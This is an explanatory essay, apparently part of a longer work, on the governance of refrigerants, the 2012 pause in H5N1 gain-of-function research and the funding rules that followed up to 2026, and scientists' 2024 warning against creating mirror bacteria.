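By then DuPont had spun off its refrigerant business as a new company, Chemours. Chemours and its American competitor Honeywell, which both sold the new low-warming refrigerants, supported the Kigali Amendment and the American Innovation and Manufacturing Act of 2020, which requires an 85 percent cut in US production and imports of HFCs by 2036. The trade association for air-conditioner makers and environmental groups such as the Natural Resources Defense Council also supported both measures. The act's main Senate sponsors came from Delaware, where Chemours has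 its headquarters, and Louisiana, where Honeywell made refrigerants at the time. The Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, opposed the act and argued that consumers would pay more for cooling. President Trump signed it in December 2020 as part of a large spending bill.

### American rules in 2026

The law's limit on the total supply of HFCs still stands. Kurt (2026) reported in *SCOTUS Declines to Hear Refrigerant Case Seeking to Curb EPA Power* that in June 2026 the Supreme Court refused to hear a challenge to the EPA's powers under the law. But in May the EPA had loosened a separate 2023 rule that set dates for new equipment to stop using the HFCs that warm the climate most. Industries got five more years, according to Chemnick (2026) in *California sues EPA over delayed climate-friendly coolant rule*, and the delay mainly benefited users of commercial refrigeration,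 such as supermarkets. The EPA said it was relieving businesses of a burden.

Many of the businesses disagreed. American manufacturers protested, probably because they had already paid to redesign their products. In June, trade groups went to court to restore the original dates, and HARDI, which represents distributors of heating and cooling equipment, called the change "legally flawed, economically reckless" (Slone 2026, *HVACR Trade Groups Challenge EPA Refrigerant Rule in Federal Court*). In July, 18 states, Washington, D.C., New York City and the NRDC also sued.

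McKenna (2026) reported in November, in *The Trump Administration Praised a Georgia Manufacturer*, that Alta Refrigeration is suing because it thinks the EPA did not loosen the rules enough. Vice President Vance had spoken at the Georgia company in 2025.

The delay may not make cooling cheaper. If supermarkets keep buying equipment that needs the old HFCs while the law continues to reduce the supply, the price of those HFCs should rise, as the price of CFCs was supposed to after 1987. Gray (2026) reports in *EPA Final Rule's Impact on R-410A Deadlines* that the trade associations also expect the rule to affect demand for refrigerants.

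Global production and consumption of HFCs peaked in 2023 and fell in 2024, according to the UN Environment Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026). The treaty's 2022 scientific assessment estimated that the amendment would avoid 0.3 to 0.5°C of warming by 2100.

### What happened to the ozone layer

Countries have ended about 99 percent of the production of ozone-depleting chemicals that the treaty controls. If current policies continue, ozone should return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world, 2045 over the Arctic and 2066 over the Antarctic. WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* repeats these dates from the 2022 assessment. The full 2026 assessment is due at the end of the year.

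The 99 percent figure excludes chemicals that factories use up in making other products, including some of the newer refrigerants. Negotiators exempted these chemicals because they assumed that only 0.5 percent would escape. Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026) found that such emissions are delaying the ozone layer's recovery, in *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer*. Together, these emissions and spacecraft debris could delay the recovery by up to ten years, into the 2070s, according to Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026).

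The size of the Antarctic ozone hole in any one year is a poor guide to the trend. The 2025 hole was one of the weakest since 1992, and the 2026 hole was the seventh-largest in 48 years of monitoring. NOAA (2026), the US government's ocean and atmosphere agency, attributed the size of the 2026 hole to an unusually large ring of winds around Antarctica, which kept more air cold enough for ozone loss. One scientist said the hole would have been one to two million square miles larger if the air still held as much of the ozone-depleting chemicals as it did in 2000.

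CFCs are greenhouse gases too. In a 2007 paper, McFarland and his colleagues estimated that by 2010 the phase-out of ozone-depleting chemicals would be preventing the equivalent of about 11 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, five to six times the cut that the Kyoto Protocol aimed for in its first period. So the switch to HFCs undid only part of the Montreal Protocol's benefit to the climate.

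### Did mixed motives make the treaty worse?

The treaty would probably have existed in some form without companies that hoped to profit. The US had banned most CFC spray cans in 1978 over the producers' objections, and in 1987 governments agreed to a much larger cut than American companies had offered. Maxwell and Briscoe think that political pressure, scientific knowledge and commercial incentives were all necessary. Their argument is more convincing for Europe, where governments had relied on their producers' advice and changed their minds as the producers did.

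The commercial motive mattered more after 1987 and hastened the end of CFCs. In April 1989 Hoechst, which earned only 0.5 percent of its turnover from CFCs, said it would stop making them by 1995. The German government then argued for the same deadline within the European Community. In 1991 DuPont executives urged the EPA to move faster, and soon afterwards President Bush brought the American deadline forward from 2000 to the end of 1995. Companies that had paid for new factories wanted CFCs off the market. The manufacturers who went to court in 2026 to keep their deadlines seem to have been in a similar position.

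The same motive made the rules on replacements worse. Producers won extra decades for HCFCs, and their close ties to refrigerator makers helped HFCs spread where hydrocarbons might have worked. Governments could have been warier of the companies' advice about replacements. DuPont knew a great deal about chemicals that could replace CFCs, but most former users solved the problem by doing without such chemicals, and DuPont had little reason to look for ways to do that.

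## What followed when flu researchers paused their riskiest experiments?

The influenza researchers who paused their work in January 2012 thought their experiments were safe and useful, and they paused to persuade everyone else. DuPont, by contrast, asked for limits on CFCs after its own scientists had concluded that the product was harmful.

### A bird flu that spread through the air

H5N1 is a bird flu virus that had killed huge numbers of chickens across Asia. By early 2012 doctors had confirmed only about 600 human cases, but nearly 60 percent had been fatal. Most patients had probably caught the virus from birds, because it rarely passes between people. Scientists disagreed about whether it could ever evolve to spread easily between people.

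In 2011 two teams produced forms of the virus that passed through the air between ferrets, the animals researchers commonly use to study how flu spreads among people. Ron Fouchier led one team, at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka, of the University of Wisconsin–Madison and the University of Tokyo, led the other. The US National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases, part of the NIH, funded both studies.

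Fouchier announced his result at a conference in Malta in September 2011. The conference newspaper quoted him as calling it "very bad news, indeed" and saying the virus spread as efficiently as seasonal flu (Cohen 2012, *Surprising Twist in Debate Over Lab-Made H5N1*). In November he told the journal Science that the virus was "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make".

With that warning, Fouchier incriminated himself and also claimed that his work was important. If such a deadly virus could become airborne, governments needed to watch for the change in nature, and his team had just shown them that it was possible. His employer, Erasmus, went further that month and posted a statement saying H5N1 spread more easily among humans than scientists had thought, which nobody had tested. Erasmus removed the sentence in mid-2012.

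At a meeting in Washington on 29 February 2012, Fouchier changed his account, saying that no ferret infected through the air had died, that the virus spread less well than seasonal flu, and that people had misunderstood his results. Anthony Fauci, who headed the institute that had funded the work, was on the same panel. He told Science that the point was much more to clarify the old data than to present new data.

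In *Science versus Spin* (2012), Peter Sandman, a risk communication consultant, compared Fouchier's statements before and after that meeting. He inferred that Fouchier had stressed the danger while he wanted attention and played it down once the attention threatened publication. ABC News had reported in January that all 40 ferrets died, and Sandman found no sign that Fouchier corrected the report. Michael Imperiale, a microbiologist on the government's advisory board, said the original paper had led him to believe that airborne infection was lethal. Fouchier insisted that the paper had said otherwise, and outsiders could not check because only the revised version was published. Sandman admits that he was guessing about the motive, but Fouchier's statements about how well the virus spread do conflict.

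### The request to withhold the details

The two teams had sent their papers to Science and Nature. That autumn the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel of outside experts that advises the US government on research others could misuse, read both. Its members worried that terrorists could copy the experiments. On 20 December 2011, on the board's advice, the government asked the journals to print the main conclusions but leave out anything that would let someone repeat the work. The journals were free to refuse, and board members knew of no earlier request like it in the life sciences. In 2005 the board had considered the same step for the reconstruction of the 1918 pandemic flu virus and decided against it.

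Paul Keim, the board's chairman, did not expect the secret to last. "The details of the nuclear bombs got out," he said in CIDRAP's *US government urges journals to omit details of two H5N1 studies* (2011). (CIDRAP is an infectious disease centre at the University of Minnesota, and its director, Michael Osterholm, sat on the board.) Keim hoped a delay would give vaccine and drug developers a head start. One of Fouchier's colleagues said the team had "grudgingly agreed". The journals were also willing, as long as the government found a way to send the details to scientists who needed them.

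The government had still not found one in February, when the World Health Organization (WHO) brought together a group of mostly influenza researchers in Geneva. They concluded that withholding the details made neither scientific nor practical sense. On 29 and 30 March the board met again to judge revised versions of the papers. It recommended publishing Kawaoka's in full, by a unanimous vote, and publishing the data and methods in Fouchier's, by 12 votes to 6.

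According to NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012), the majority thought the viruses did not appear to be both highly deadly and airborne, so nobody could soon misuse the papers. They also thought the data might help health officials watch for dangerous changes in wild viruses, and feared that other countries would accuse the United States of hiding health information. The six dissenters thought Fouchier's virus looked as harmful as natural H5N1, and that existing surveillance was too slow to use the data. The board therefore disagreed about how harmful his virus was, which was also the point on which Fouchier's public account had changed.

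By April the US government no longer objected to publication, but according to CIDRAP's *NIH endorses recommendation to publish H5N1 studies* (2012), the Dutch government was using export-control law to keep Fouchier from sending his revised paper to Science. It later let him go ahead. Nature published Kawaoka's paper in May and Science published Fouchier's in June.

### Sixty days that became a year

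On 20 January 2012, between the board's two decisions, 39 influenza researchers announced a 60-day pause in a letter that Science and Nature both published. They agreed not to do any work that might make H5N1 spread more easily among mammals, or to experiment with the airborne viruses they already had. The letter did not mention delaying the two papers.

The signers said they were pausing because governments needed time to decide what to do and scientists needed "to clearly explain the benefits of this important research". They also wanted to assure the public that the laboratories were secure. Kawaoka hoped calm discussion would help scientists and security experts "find ways to enable the research to go forward", according to Scientific American's *Scientists Call for 60-Day Suspension of Mutant Flu Research* (2012).

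Keim, Fouchier and Kawaoka came up with the idea of the pause and modelled it partly on the gene splicers' moratorium of the 1970s. But the resemblance was slight. Paul Berg and his colleagues had put off experiments because they could not rule out harm, whereas the flu researchers had finished theirs, written them up and declared them safe. In CIDRAP's *Researchers announce pause in controversial H5N1 studies* (2012), Fouchier said it was "a pity that it has come to this" and acknowledged that he and his colleagues worried about the government stopping such work.

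The pause had little effect on the field at first. Fauci pointed out that it involved only a handful of groups, most of them funded by the NIH. The NIH and other American agencies also promised to observe it, so those groups could hardly have continued their experiments even if they had wanted to.

At the Geneva meeting in February, the experts recommended extending the pause until national authorities had settled the safety conditions, and the researchers agreed. By October, three of those researchers, Fouchier, García-Sastre and Kawaoka, were arguing in *The Pause on Avian H5N1 Influenza Virus Transmission Research Should Be Ended* that scientists with their governments' approval should start again. They agreed that nobody should work in countries where the rules were undecided, but thought it unreasonable to wait for all of them to decide.

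CIDRAP's *Experts ponder H5N1 research moratorium issues* (2012) describes the replies that others published in the same journal. Stanley Falkow, who had helped to write the gene-splicing rules, wanted the pause to continue until scientists had a plan. So did Fauci, although he thought the benefits of the work outweighed the risks. He wrote that the discussions might even lead to agreement that some experiments should never happen. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch and the immunologist Barry Bloom, both at Harvard, wanted an explicit comparison of risks and benefits before anyone funded more of the work.

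In December the NIH held a workshop on draft rules for funding H5N1 experiments. On 23 January 2013, 40 scientists declared the moratorium over because its aims "have been met in some countries and are close to being met in others". The United States had not yet settled its rules, so Kawaoka had to wait, but Fouchier planned to resume within weeks the part of his work that did not depend on NIH money.

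### Responsibility or public relations?

When the pause began, NIH director Francis Collins and Fauci praised the researchers for "great responsibility and flexibility." Their praise was predictable, since their agency had paid for the experiments. Osterholm's praise carries more weight because he was on the board that had asked for the details to be withheld. He called the pause a very positive step but thought 60 days was far too short to work out an international policy.

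Sandman thought the public had learned nothing from the pause. In *The Moratorium on H5N1 Bioengineering Research* (2013), he called it "a communication strategy" that was "never a significant safety precaution". It did not bind military laboratories or scientists who had not signed, and the signers were always going to start again. He thought its purpose was to buy time to persuade people that the risk was negligible. He also thought nobody wanted a real exchange, and cited the draft agenda for the December workshop, which had 73 speakers, moderators and panellists over sixteen and a half hours, or less than 14 minutes each, without counting meals.

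In CIDRAP's *Research moratorium on modified H5N1 viruses ends* (2013), Richard Ebright, a molecular biologist at Rutgers University, called the decision to end the pause "premature and irresponsible" because no independent body had compared the risks with the benefits. He added that people with an interest in the research had dominated the year's meetings. Nature's editors agreed that an independent assessment was missing, but they credited the pause with making scientists justify the claimed benefits more carefully and explain their safety precautions better.

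The signers would have accepted some of this, since their letter gave explaining the benefits of the research as one purpose of the pause. *Freeze on mutant-flu research set to thaw* (Butler, 2012) reports that the Geneva meeting led to a campaign to influence public opinion. After the pause ended, Richard Webby, another signer, said the biggest lesson was that scientists could do better at highlighting the benefits. But the signers kept to the pause for ten months longer than they had promised, and they did not all have the same aim. Ilaria Capua, an Italian flu researcher who had signed, asked whether the experiments should continue at all, and worried that in 20 years 200 laboratories might have such viruses.

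### Two groups of scientists and two estimates

Interest in the work grew after the pause. Klotz and Sylvester (2014) report in *The Consequences of a Lab Escape of a Potential Pandemic Pathogen* that 22 virologists then wrote to *Science* and *Nature* about their plans to do similar research on H7N9, another bird flu that had begun to kill people in China.

Then in 2014 three accidents came to light in American government laboratories. Workers at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) had handled live anthrax that they believed was dead, and the CDC had also contaminated a mild flu sample with H5N1. Forgotten vials of smallpox virus turned up on the NIH campus. None of these accidents involved airborne H5N1, but if the country's leading laboratories made such mistakes, others could too.

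On 14 July the Cambridge Working Group (2014) called for scientists to curtail the creation of "potential pandemic pathogens" until there was an objective, quantitative assessment of the risks and benefits, and a comparison with safer methods. Its 18 original signers included Lipsitch, Bloom, Ebright, Osterholm and Imperiale. They proposed a modern version of Asilomar as a starting point.

Two weeks later 36 scientists, including Fouchier and Kawaoka, replied as Scientists for Science. They were confident that research on dangerous pathogens could be safe, and thought it essential for understanding disease. They argued that its risks and benefits were difficult to compare in advance, because its results were often unexpected and built up over time. They preferred investing in well-run laboratories to restricting "the types of experiments that are done". They pointed out that regulators already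 watched this work closely, unlike gene splicing in 1975. Paul Duprex of Boston University, one of the group's founders, said in CIDRAP's *Scientists voice support for research on dangerous pathogens* that some people were "scare-mongering in the public".

The two groups overlapped a little. Imperiale signed both statements, as he and a co-author explained in a comment in NIH's *Gain of Function Deliberative Process Written Public Comments* (2022). They saw important benefits in the research and worried about safety, but neither supported a moratorium.

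The risk estimates were much further apart. Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby, another of the working group's signers, used records of infections in high-security laboratories to estimate that each year of such work in one laboratory carried a 0.01 to 0.1 percent chance of starting a pandemic, which might kill between 2 million and 1.4 billion people. At the higher chance, that is 2,000 to 1.4 million expected deaths per laboratory per year, the range that *Gain-of-Function Research*, an ethical analysis, repeats. At the lower chance, it is 200 to 140,000.

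Fouchier started from the same data, reduced the risk to allow for his own laboratory's special precautions, and concluded that the laboratory would cause a pandemic once in 33 billion years. Lipsitch and Inglesby's estimate of the risk was at least three million times as high. Fouchier's estimate depends on the precautions working as planned. The CDC's accidents show why that is doubtful, since careful containment does not help much when people don't know that a sample is dangerous.

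The government later commissioned its own study from a contractor, Gryphon Scientific. According to *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, the study put the yearly chance of an accidental pandemic from all such research in the United States at 0.002 to 0.1 percent, or one every 1,000 to 50,000 years. That is lower than the critics' estimate for the field but far above Fouchier's. Gryphon thought the danger from deliberate misuse was about the same size.

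The risk also depends on how many laboratories do the work. There were 14 by 2017, according to *Modeling the effects of routine screening for accidental lab-acquired infections*. If Lipsitch and Inglesby were right and each laboratory carried the same risk, the work would cause a pandemic about once every 70 to 700 years.

Nobody put a comparable number on the benefits. Supporters said that knowing which changes to look for would give early warning of a pandemic and help choose vaccines. Lipsitch and three colleagues answered that predicting a flu virus's behaviour from its genes was highly speculative, and that years could pass before anyone sequenced a sample. Both sides may be right, because knowledge that was of little use with the surveillance of 2012 could be more useful with better surveillance.

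Sandman also noticed that he could usually predict, from an expert's position on publication, how that person would answer three unrelated and disputed questions: whether ferrets were a good guide to humans, how many mild H5N1 cases doctors had missed, and whether a flu strain that reappeared in 1977 had come from a laboratory.

### From a review to a funding pause

American rules on this work became stricter in several steps. The table shows how each step would have affected a new experiment like the ferret studies if scientists had applied for federal funding.

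| Date | Rule | Effect on an experiment like the ferret studies |
|---|---|---|
| March 2012 | Policy on "dual-use" research, which others could misuse | The funding agency weighed the risks and could refuse |
| February 2013 | Health department's H5N1 framework | It had to meet seven criteria and pass a review above the NIH |
| October 2014 | Funding pause | No money unless the work was urgently necessary |
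| December 2017 | Health department's framework for enhanced viruses | Money possible again after departmental review |
| May 2025 | Executive order | Funding suspended |
| July 2026 | Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research | No federal money |

The 2013 framework, which came out four weeks after the pause ended, required scientists to show that there was no safer way to answer their question and that they could control the risks. The virus also had to be one that could arise naturally. Epstein (2025), in *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*, regards this last criterion as the most important. Without it, researchers might create a virus that would never otherwise have threatened anyone, and only their research could cause an outbreak.

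On 17 October 2014, in response to that summer's accidents, the government went further and stopped funding projects that it could reasonably expect to make influenza or two dangerous coronaviruses, SARS and MERS, more harmful or more contagious in mammals through the air. The head of an agency could exempt work that was "urgently necessary to protect the public health or national security". Collins said in 2017 that the pause had halted 21 projects and that the NIH had later let ten of them continue, five on flu and five on MERS.

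The pause lasted more than three years, during which Gryphon did its study, the national academies held two conferences and the advisory board wrote recommendations. In December 2017 the health department replaced the pause with a framework that required a departmental panel to review projects involving any virus that scientists had enhanced and that was likely to spread widely and cause severe disease in people. Surveillance and vaccine production were exempt.

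The panel reviewed only three projects in its first five years. It approved work by Kawaoka and Fouchier without announcing it, and the public learned of the approvals in February 2019, when Science reported them. Lipsitch and Inglesby complained that the government would not explain its reasons. The researchers had at least announced their 2012 pause, but even critics who followed the subject closely did not know that the work was about to restart.

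### The dispute over COVID-19

The pandemic that began in Wuhan in late 2019 turned an argument among specialists into a national one. The NIH had given grants to EcoHealth Alliance, a New York non-profit, which passed some of the money to the Wuhan Institute of Virology for research on bat coronaviruses. In 2021 Fauci told the Senate that the NIH had never funded gain-of-function research there, and Senator Rand Paul accused him of lying.

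They were partly using the same words for different things. Scientists use "gain of function" to describe far more work than the rules covered. Epstein writes that this ambiguity complicated policy and public debate for a decade. In May 2024 a senior NIH official told Congress that the agency had funded gain-of-function research in Wuhan in the general sense, but not the kind it regulated.

Nobody has established where the virus came from or shown that an NIH-funded experiment produced it. Many virologists think it spread from animals sold at a market. The FBI, the Department of Energy and the CIA have leaned towards a laboratory accident, none with high confidence. The question still influenced policy because voters could now imagine a laboratory accident. The editorial *The American Academy of Microbiology discusses gain-of-function research of concern* describes the pandemic as reigniting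 a controversy that scientists had never resolved.

In December 2022 Congress told the White House to review its policies and barred the health department from funding research on dangerous pathogens in countries of concern. In May 2024 the White House issued a policy that combined the rules on dual-use research with those on enhanced pandemic viruses and applied to all federal agencies. Epstein criticises it for dropping the criterion that a virus must be able to arise naturally. Like the earlier rules, it covered only government-funded research.

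### The order of 2025 and the ban of 2026

Universities had spent a year preparing for the 2024 policy, which was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. On 5 May President Trump signed an executive order to replace it. He told agencies to stop funding "dangerous gain-of-function research" in countries of concern and to suspend it in the United States until new rules were ready, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025). He also asked for a plan to govern research without federal money, which no earlier policy had covered.

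Two days later the NIH stopped accepting applications for such work. In July Nature reported that the agency had suspended dozens of studies, including some on tuberculosis. The order gave the White House science office 120 days to write new rules, but the rules took more than a year.

The result was the US government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), dated 20 July. It bans federal money for research on any biological agent that meets two conditions. The work must seek, achieve or carry a substantial risk of one of seven outcomes, and it must be capable of serious harm to society. The outcomes are:

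- making the agent more harmful
- weakening immunity or vaccines against it
- making it resist treatment or escape detection
- helping it survive or spread
- changing which hosts or tissues it infects
- making people, animals or plants more susceptible to it
- recreating an extinct agent

The science office counts creating mirror organisms under the first of these. The 2011 experiments aimed at the fourth and fifth, so the government would almost certainly refuse to fund them today.

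Research that "could potentially" have one of these outcomes needs approval from a new independent body, which must confirm that it is not the banned kind. Scientists judge their own proposals and sign a statement, which an official at their institution certifies. If a project unexpectedly becomes dangerous, they must stop at once and report it within 24 hours. Anyone who breaks the rules, or fails to recognise that they apply, can lose existing grants and become ineligible for federal life-science money for up to five years. Institutions must also accept that their compliance matters to whether the government pays them, which makes it easier to sue them for false claims. The review body may check up to a quarter of the statements that work is not dangerous.

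Critics had identified two of the policy's weaknesses before it existed. One is its definition of risky research. A 2021 article, *COVID‐19 and the gain of function debates*, called for a more precise account of which experiments raise safety concerns. The government now bans projects with a "substantial risk" of a bad outcome and reviews those that "could potentially" have one, but it gives no number to separate the two. A scientist who might lose five years of funding for guessing wrong has good reason to avoid the whole subject, including its safe parts. The government also says that some of this research will help to develop medicines and that people should weigh this benefit against the harm, which is hard to reconcile with an outright ban.

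The other weakness is private research. Epstein had pointed out that extending the rules to it would take new regulations or a new law, and the science office concedes that it needs further legislation to stop all such work in the United States. A company that takes no federal money is only "strongly encouraged" to follow the policy, though refusing may count against it later. A university with federal grants must report even the dangerous research it does with non-federal money. Computer-only research remains legal unless it involves a foreign institution or person of concern.

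In a notice dated 28 July 2026, *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, NIH said that projects it had flagged in 2025 would stay paused until its guidance and the review body were ready. The guidance was due by 17 November and the review body by 18 October.

### Did the pause delay outside control or prepare it?

The pause seems to have contributed to new rules, though some would probably have followed the two papers without it. It gave the NIH time to draft its 2013 framework and consult flu researchers about it, and the researchers cited such work when they ended the pause. Epstein considers that framework the basis of all later American policies on these viruses. But the advisory board had already recommended a review process for dual-use research in 2007, and the government revived the idea in March 2012.

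If the signers hoped to keep the government from stopping their work, they gained less than two years. The government's funding pause began 21 months after theirs ended, and its immediate cause was incidents involving anthrax and smallpox in other laboratories. The signers might have made better use of 2012 by seeking the independent assessment that Ebright and Nature's editors wanted. No such assessment existed until Gryphon finished its study in 2016, which it did only because the government had ordered one. An earlier assessment might not have helped the researchers, though, since Gryphon's estimate was much less reassuring than Fouchier's.

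The biologists who paused gene splicing saw their rules loosen within five years, while the flu researchers' rules kept tightening, partly because the experiments differed. Gene splicers feared accidental by-products, and years of work without harm showed that these were unlikely. Flu researchers were deliberately making a virus more contagious, and nobody could ethically test how dangerous it was to people. Years without an accident were mildly reassuring at best, since a single accident could outweigh them all.

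Many of the groups lost federal support for some projects between 2014 and 2017, but the number of laboratories doing this work rose from two in 2011 to 14 in 2017. Fouchier and Kawaoka both won approval for new NIH-funded work afterwards. The serious loss of funding came in 2025, and the pandemic had far more to do with it than anything the researchers had said about their own viruses. Fouchier can still seek European funding, but American scientists depend more heavily on the NIH. The suspensions have also affected people who never made a virus more contagious, including researchers who study tuberculosis, a bacterial disease.

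## What happened when scientists warned against mirror bacteria before anyone could make them?

In December 2024, 38 scientists warned against making mirror bacteria, which they thought nobody would be able to make for at least ten years. Some of the scientists had been working towards making them. The flu researchers who paused their work in 2012, by contrast, had already finished their most dangerous experiments.

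### Left-handed and right-handed molecules

Many molecules come in two forms that mirror each other, like left and right hands. Both forms have the same atoms joined in the same order, but neither can be rotated to match the other. Living things overwhelmingly use one form of each such molecule. In every known organism, the building blocks of DNA are right-handed and those of proteins are left-handed.

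Molecules in a cell work by fitting together, so a protein with the wrong handedness cannot do its normal job. "My left glove won't fit my right hand," as Katarzyna Adamala, a synthetic biologist at the University of Minnesota, put it in Scientific American's *Creating ‘Mirror Life’ Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn*.

A mirror bacterium would consist entirely of the reversed forms. Given food it could use, it would grow like an ordinary bacterium, but immune systems might respond weakly to it because they recognise bacteria largely by the shapes of their molecules. The viruses that normally kill bacteria could not infect it, and many of the microbes that eat bacteria might not eat it.

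Single mirror molecules carry much less risk because they cannot multiply. They are also useful, since the body breaks them down slowly, so a drug made from them may last longer.

### From research goal to warning

Scientists had thought of the danger by 1992, when a group wrote in *Science* that mirror organisms would have "built-in immunity to attack from normal life", according to the magazine article *Danger in the mirror* (Ireland, 2026). The remark had little effect. *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all* (Ornes, 2026) describes how some 30 synthetic biologists and ethicists met in Virginia in February 2019 to suggest exciting, high-risk projects for the US National Science Foundation, and mirror bacteria were a strong candidate.

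That year the foundation awarded $4 million to a team that included Neal Devaraj of the University of California, San Diego, and Farren Isaacs of Yale. UC San Diego's *Researchers ‘Handed’ $4M to Boot-Up Mirror Cell Synthesis* lists assessing "the risks and rewards of mirror life" among the aims, so the team had safety in mind. European and Chinese agencies also paid for related work.

The closer look at the danger began at Open Philanthropy, a large American grant-maker, where someone in the biosecurity group suggested investigating mirror life, according to Ornes. In 2019 the organisation began funding Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to study biosecurity questions, including mirror life. Esvelt later signed the warning.

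In *A Firebreak for Mirror Life*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, Adamala describes how the people doing the research missed the problem. She was excited to be solving one part of a big puzzle. She had no training in ecology or medicine, and the project had no one to warn her about ecological or medical risks. She joined the early discussions of the risk only because she also happened to work on biosafety. The group could not think of a sure way to make mirror organisms safe, and she began to argue against creating them. She thinks the case shows that scientists can regulate themselves, but also that they were lucky.

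### What the 38 scientists asked for

The warning, *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024), was published in *Science*, accompanied by a technical report of almost 300 pages. According to an article by two of the signatories in Think Global Health, the 38 people who signed included two Nobel laureates and 16 members of national academies. In *The Dangers of Mirrored Life*, McCarty and Moorhouse name Adamala, Michael Kay of the University of Utah and the holders of the 2019 grant among the front-runners who had changed their minds. Thomas Inglesby, who had helped estimate the risk of the flu experiments, also signed.

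Adamala and colleagues wrote that most of them had been sceptical of the danger at first, but that they now could not rule out a mirror bacterium spreading through many ecosystems and causing lethal infections in a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, including humans. They called their analysis "necessarily uncertain".

The scientists who gave the warning considered the usual safety measures and found them inadequate. A mirror bacterium could be designed to depend on something that exists only in the laboratory, but it might evolve to survive without it, or someone might remove the dependence on purpose. High-security laboratories have accidents. New antibiotics and resistant crops might protect some people and some fields, but nobody could treat all the world's soil, water and wildlife.

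The benefits, they thought, were small. Mirror bacteria might one day help to manufacture mirror molecules, but chemists can make those in other ways.

They concluded that nobody should create mirror organisms, even with safeguards, unless compelling evidence showed they would not be extraordinarily dangerous. They asked for several things:

- Research whose goal is to create mirror bacteria should not be permitted, and funders should say they won't pay for it.
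- Governments and scientists should prevent anyone from making certain major components, such as a complete set of mirror genes.
- Governments should consider further laws, and a system for monitoring purchases of some mirror materials.
- Scientists should study how immune systems react to mirror molecules and how to detect mirror bacteria, without making any.

They wanted no new restrictions on mirror molecules for drugs and research, or on most work on synthetic cells of the ordinary kind.

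### Objections to the warning

Some scientists think the danger is speculative. Scientific American reported that the biochemist Andrew Ellington considered the alarm premature and the danger overstated. The Congressional Research Service's *Mirror Life* notes that some researchers question calling for moratoria before anyone has shown that mirror life is feasible or harmful.

David Perrin, a biochemist at the University of British Columbia, has made more specific criticisms. In BBC Science Focus' *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* (2026), he says that short chains of mirror amino acids have provoked strong immune responses in some animal studies. He argues that several common antibiotics do not depend on handedness, so they ought to work against mirror bacteria, and that chemists could fairly easily make mirror versions of the others. He expects drug-resistant germs to be the greater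 threat.

The evidence on immunity is mixed. Adamala and colleagues cite experiments in which mirror proteins resisted being cut up, a step the immune system relies on, and did not reliably lead to antibodies. These results and Perrin's come from molecules, and a whole bacterium might behave differently. The warners have somewhat better support on antibiotics. Ireland reports that computer simulations by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British policy institute, suggest few existing ones would work. Perrin's point about making new antibiotics does not address much of the warners' argument, because antibiotics would protect patients but not forests or insects.

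Devaraj and Isaacs, who had signed the warning, made a different complaint. With a philosopher and two ethicists, they wrote that it was "strong but incomplete" (Evans, Callender and colleagues, 2025). They agreed that nobody should make mirror bacteria, but thought the warning had not made clear which earlier steps were acceptable. Readers might conclude that every step short of the last was allowed, or that none was, and the second reading could stifle biochemistry in general. They wanted the field to agree on barriers where scientists and the public would stop and reassess. Their model was the rule in human gene editing that scientists may alter a patient's cells but may not make changes that children inherit. That rule has held for about 50 years.

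Their strongest candidate for a barrier was the mirror ribosome, a reversed form of the machine that makes a cell's proteins. A scientist who made one would know it, so nobody could cross the barrier by accident. But people also disagree most about this barrier. Paul-Enguerrand Fady, a biosecurity expert at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, told Ireland that he would rather nobody made a mirror ribosome, but he could accept one for manufacturing drugs if nobody ever put it into a cell.

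A RAND Corporation scientist, replying to the five in Issues in Science and Technology, thought stopping points would not be enough. The scientist argued that people who want to cause a catastrophe cannot do the long, expensive basic research, so honest researchers should avoid doing it for them. The scientist wanted a gap wide enough to keep such people out, even if that meant giving up some useful science. Sebastian Oehm, a signatory, also wants research to stop well short of the final step, but he told BBC Science Focus that this debate is easier than most because mirror molecules are useful and not very dangerous, while mirror bacteria are the opposite.

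Finally, a warning may give somebody the idea of making mirror bacteria. George Church, a Harvard geneticist who signed the paper, discussed in Noema's *The Doomsday Organism* what a mischievous reader could do with published work. Kalra, Crawford and colleagues (2026), in the RAND study *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, think a government might pursue mirror life as a weapon if it believed it could control it. They still reject secrecy, because the materials and skills are spread around the world and secrecy would make rival countries suspicious. The physicists' experience in 1940 supports them, since Soviet scientists noticed when American papers on fission stopped appearing.

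The signatories also published their warning while the knowledge was of little use to anyone. Researchers estimate that making mirror microbes would take 10 to 30 years and about half a billion dollars, according to The Scientist's *Mirror Microbes Could End All Life on Earth*. By contrast, the flu researchers in 2011 had complete instructions that somebody could have copied. The estimate is only a forecast, though, and the cost would not stop a large state. RAND has since published advice on how to talk about the subject, *Principles for Communicating the Risks of Mirror Life* (Parker, Crawford and colleagues, 2026).

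### What institutions have done since

The signatories set up the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, led by signatory James Smith, to hold meetings. In February 2025 participants at the Asilomar anniversary conference signed a statement that nobody should create mirror life unless research convincingly showed it posed no severe risk. In June nearly 100 scientists and ethicists met in Paris, and many thought self-regulation was not enough, according to a news report quoted on Slashdot. Further meetings followed in Manchester and at the US National Academies. The proceedings of the National Academies meeting, *Mirror Image Biology* (2026), leave the main questions open. The organisers planned another meeting in Singapore for autumn 2026.

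UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a precautionary global moratorium. *Mirror Life*, from the UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board, rated the risks of mirror molecules as low and those of self-replicating mirror life as "extraordinarily high", and called for a global forum to agree on red lines. Several American funders said they would not pay for research aimed at mirror life. Britain's main public research funder went less far, adding mirror biology to its guidance on research that others might misuse.

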